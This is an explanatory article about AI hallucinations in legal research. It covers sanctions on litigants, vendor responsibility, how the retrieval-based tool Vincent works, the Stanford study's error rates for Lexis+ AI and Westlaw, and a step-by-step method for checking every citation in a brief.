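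On a 2024 podcast, Walters called fines against people without lawyers "the biggest tragedy of all". He said lawyers can read the cases and can usually get specialized research tools, while the people who most need help may be using the tools that hurt them most. Although his company sold specialized research tools, the concern is reasonable. Anyone can look up a citation for free on Google Scholar or CourtListener, but telling whether a real case supports the argument takes more legal knowledge.

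Courts sometimes make self-represented litigants pay for fabricated citations, but more often warn them. Elrod cites a 2025 order from a federal court in Mississippi that required one litigant to cover Amazon's costs of responding to such citations. In early May 2026, Charlotin's database listed 24 American decisions from 23 to 30 April that involved self-represented litigants, and none carried a financial penalty. Five of the 12 involving lawyers did. Fabricated citations can also hurt a litigant's case. In the same week, an Iowa appeals court treated one person's arguments as waived for lack of valid authority, and a federal court in Arizona struck another's motion.

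### The companies that make and sell the tools

For people without lawyers, the most promising safeguards have to come from chatbot companies. One example is the built-in citation checks that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson proposed. Pfefferkorn says companies that sell AI to lawyers also have a responsibility and must not oversell their products or hide the products' shortcomings.

In a case involving the insurer State Farm, the company's outside lawyers admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight court filings. According to Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI mistakenly believed that her legal platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She still had a duty to check, but if a seller's marketing gave her that idea, it is hard to see why she or her client should bear the whole cost.

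Courts could hold a seller liable without excusing the lawyer. A judge would sanction whoever signed the filing, and the lawyer or client could then seek compensation from a company that had misdescribed its product. The main argument against this is that companies cannot control what users file, and that the risk of lawsuits might drive cheap legal tools off the market. Walters similarly said in 2019 that laws against unauthorized legal practice could deter developers from helping people who cannot afford a lawyer.

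In the same article he wrote that consumers need protection from faulty software as much as from unqualified human advisers. That is the closest he came to accepting that sellers bear responsibility, and he did not suggest on either podcast that they share liability with lawyers. In 2024 he told listeners that tools like Vincent "don't hallucinate", which gave lawyers who believed him less reason to follow his advice to read every case. Pfefferkorn's Stanford colleagues, however, have since found hallucinations in rival products.

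## How to check AI legal research

Walters tells lawyers to do their research with a tool built for law. He promotes Vincent, which he helped build at vLex and which uses retrieval-augmented generation. As he explained on the Institute for Justice podcast in March 2024, the software first finds legal documents relevant to the question. It then gives the question and those documents to a language model and tells it to answer only from the documents.

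### How Vincent works

The search step replaces the keyword searches that lawyers had relied on for about 30 years. In a keyword search, a lawyer guesses which words a judge would have used and asks for, say, "standard" within five words of "liability". If the judge put those words six apart, the case doesn't come up, though hundreds of irrelevant ones might. Vincent uses vector search, which searches by meaning. It turns every document and the lawyer's question into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers, and then picks the documents closest to the question. Walters said this produces about 16 documents, where a keyword search might return 300 or 3,000.

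Those documents then go to the model, which in 2024 was GPT-4. Walters said vLex could swap in a competitor's model by changing a setting. If a lawyer asked for the negligence standard in Ohio, Vincent would produce a memo in about seven minutes. Walters also said much of the work on Vincent went into training it to output "I don't know" when it had no basis for an answer.

Lawyers can see which documents the answer came from. In an interview with Legal Talk Network (2025), Walters compared this to the list of ingredients on packaged food. He wants lawyers to read the sources critically and exclude any they don't want to use. The documents come from the collection that Fastcase and vLex spent 25 years building, now the Clio Library. The library includes a citator, Cert, which lawyers can use to check whether a decision is still good law.

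### Where the method fails

"These tools don't hallucinate," Walters said on the 2024 podcast. He meant the whole class, since he had just mentioned competing products from Casetext, Thomson Reuters and Lexis.

Later in the same episode, Paul Sherman described asking a legal AI tool how the Supreme Court distinguishes speech from conduct under the First Amendment. The tool missed *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which contains the test he wanted, and gave him a similar test for a different question. If the search step misses the key case, telling the model to use only the retrieved documents makes matters worse, because it steers the model away from anything else it may have learned in training.

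Three weeks after Walters made his claim, researchers at Stanford and Yale began testing it on his competitors. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), documented errors at each stage of the process.

Some errors began with the search. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. They suspect that the search matched the name "Luther" and the word "judge". A search for the closest documents will always find some, even when none fits the request.

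Sometimes the tool found a relevant decision but misread it. Westlaw's assistant cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who takes the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement about the online game *Second Life* as the court's position.

Other errors came from outdated law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current and cited *People v. Lopez* for it, although *Lopez* overturned the rule.

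All the cases in these answers exist, so a lawyer who checked only for invented ones would have accepted every answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than fabricated cases because they are harder to spot.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues put together 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

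Between March and May 2024, the researchers put these questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without search. They graded the answers by hand. A grader who had not seen the original marks agreed with the original marks on 85% of a sample.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or cited no authority. The last column below is calculated from the other columns and leaves out incomplete answers.

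| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

An AI tool that often says "I don't know," which Walters values, can still be unreliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer, largely because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were wrong or badly sourced.

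Better search would fix only some of these hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search results looked relevant.

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates don't measure how often the tools fail in a lawyer's everyday work. The products have also changed since, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. But the results show that Walters's statement was wrong about legal AI in March 2024.

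His claim is easier to defend if "hallucinate" means only inventing cases. LexisNexis used the word in roughly that sense when it advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and its links did lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. The claim has exceptions even in the narrow sense. Westlaw's assistant, for example, made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

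### Tests that included Vincent

Magesh and colleagues did not test Vincent. They named it among the newer products that were even harder for outsiders to get access to.

Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested Vincent in a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Vincent raised productivity by about 38% to 115% on the tasks where it made a statistically significant difference. Students who used it produced roughly as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. This is good evidence for Walters's advice to choose a specialized tool. It is weaker evidence that Vincent doesn't hallucinate, because the researchers graded the students' finished work, and students could have corrected the tool's mistakes.

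Vincent also appeared in two comparisons in early 2025. Law librarians in Southern California ran one, and Walters said Vincent gave the deepest answers and found some correct ones that Lexis and Westlaw missed. The librarians still regarded AI research as a starting point. The other, by the testing company Vals AI, compared legal tools with human lawyers. Walters said Vincent did about as well as the lawyers or better on four of its five tasks. He added that these mostly involved extracting information from documents supplied to it, which is a different skill from finding the right case.

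By then Walters was describing Vincent's answers as first drafts. He said lawyers had to verify them as they would the work of an excellent associate.

### Legal AI in court, and Clio's promises

Lawyers have also got into trouble with tools made for the profession. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi found hallucinations in filings from both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*. One had used a product for in-house company lawyers that was trained on Texas law, and the judge sanctioned her partly for knowing it was wrong for a Mississippi case. Another had used a tool called First Draft and also faced questions about hallucinations in a bankruptcy case. The judge fined these two out-of-state lawyers, barred them from her district for two years, and referred the two local lawyers, who had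 signed the filings, for discipline.

Clio competes with the makers of such tools and tells the story partly to recommend its own. But the Texas example shows that lawyers who follow Walters's advice to use a legal tool need one that covers the law governing their case.

Clio's claims for its products vary widely. A podcast summary, Clio's *The Intersection of AI, Legal Reasoning, and Access to Justice*, credits retrieval-augmented generation with cutting hallucination rates "to near zero". In April 2026 the company put up billboards in New York and explained them in a post, *Any AI can generate answers. Ours can defend them* (2026). The post claims that other legal tools fabricate citations even with their verification features on, because the model writes an answer first and the software checks it afterward. It says Vincent takes each citation from the source material.

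That criticism of competitors has some support. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's assistant wrote statements first and added citations in a second pass. They also saw it repeat points from overruled cases without citing those cases, so the user had no citation to check. But Clio gives no error rate for Vincent, and a model that takes a citation from a real document can still misstate what it says.

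Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* makes a much more cautious promise than Walters did in 2024. It says lawyers who use Clio's tools "will catch most hallucinations" before they file, and that they should read the cases anyway. The post also describes hallucinations as extraordinarily rare, at about one documented instance per 41,000 American cases. As the post notes, this figure leaves out hallucinations that nobody caught, and the total number of cases includes those in which nobody used AI.

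None of these posts carries Walters's name as author, so the wording is Clio's.

### Checking a brief with 19 citations

Walters's rule is to read every case. Clio's advice and the errors that Magesh and colleagues found suggest what a lawyer should look for in each one:

1. Look up the citation in a database of court decisions, and confirm that the names, court and year match. This step would have exposed *Varghese*.
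2. Read the decision and work out what the court held. The passage in question may be one side's argument, a dissent or a description of a ruling that the court went on to reverse.
3. Compare every quotation with the original, and ask whether the holding supports the sentence in the brief.
4. Use a citator to see whether the decision is still good law, and make sure it applies in the court where the case is being heard.

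Even when a citator shows no problem with a decision, the lawyer has to check the older cases that the decision relies on. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned. But the answer came from that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

A lawyer can't verify a citation by asking the chatbot that produced it whether the case is real, as Schwartz found out. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot connected to a case database can help find errors. The lawyer still needs to open the decision, because the chatbot's assurance also has to be verified.

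Clio gives the example of a brief with 19 citations, all real except the fourteenth. A lawyer who checks only the first five will find five genuine cases and probably feel reassured. Checking five at random is little better, with a 74% chance (14 in 19) of missing the false one. That chance is still 47% with ten checked and 5.3% with 18, so the lawyer has to check all 19 to be at least 95% sure of finding it.

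In practice, the lawyer doesn't know whether any of the citations are false. If each of the 19 citations in a brief independently has a 1 in 19 chance of being false, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Even after five have turned out to be genuine, there is still a 53% chance of a false one among the other 14. Sampling suits a factory that can tolerate a few defective parts and wants to estimate how many there are, but even one false citation is too many in a brief.

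Checking 19 cases at ten minutes each takes more than three hours, while Vincent's memo took seven minutes. Magesh and colleagues object that checking every statement by hand undercuts the efficiency that vendors promise. This is a fair objection to Walters's claim that a week's research now takes minutes. The tools are still useful, because a lawyer would have had to read the important cases anyway, and finding them is often the slow part. Sherman said one search that would probably have taken him a couple of hours took ten minutes.

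Clio suggests that lawyers in a hurry at least click each link and pull a supporting quotation from the case. That would expose the fourteenth citation but might not expose a misread holding.

Lawyers need to check their opponents' citations as well. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for hallucinated citations. According to Clio, the court refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side should have caught the errors.

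Some judges want lawyers to be more suspicious from the start. Thomson Reuters' *Real talk* (2026), an announcement for an online event, describes courts as moving from "trust but verify" to "do not trust until verified". The report behind it, Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), draws on 17 interviews, nine of them with judges and judicial officers, so it can't show how widely courts share that view.

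### Human judgment and overreliance

Walters sees legal work as a series of tasks. He told Legal Talk Network that software can take over some of them, but that the most important ones, especially those at the end, require human judgment. A client who knows the law still needs to know what to do, and Walters wants a lawyer to answer that question. This view suits his business, since he sells to lawyers, but it also fits the evidence that somebody has to catch the tools' errors.

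Using judgment at the end isn't always enough, though. A lawyer can read all 19 cases in a brief and never learn that the search missed a twentieth, which decides the matter. None of the four checks above would have led Sherman to *Holder*, and he noticed it was missing because he already knew the case.

So it matters how lawyers acquire such knowledge. The Legal Talk Network interviewer mentioned reports of doctors who got used to AI and then performed worse without it than they had before. Walters called the same danger in law "a real concern". His model is the calculator, which students use after they have learned arithmetic. On the 2024 podcast, he had likewise defended making first-year law students do research in printed books.

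But in the 2025 interview he also said that document review, research and drafting "never trained law students or associates to become great lawyers". He would rather train them in discernment, counseling and empathy. This is hard to reconcile with his advice on checking, because telling a holding from a passing remark takes practice, and lawyers have traditionally got much of that practice from research. The comparison with a calculator is also generous, since a calculator is much more reliable than a tool that gets one answer in six wrong.

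His larger worry is whole systems that nobody understands. In 2024 he cited Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines run the economy well until they start to go wrong and people can't work out why. He thought high-frequency stock trading already worked somewhat like that. In law, he imagined plaintiffs filing suits automatically, defendants using AI to answer so many suits, and overwhelmed courts using AI to decide the cases.
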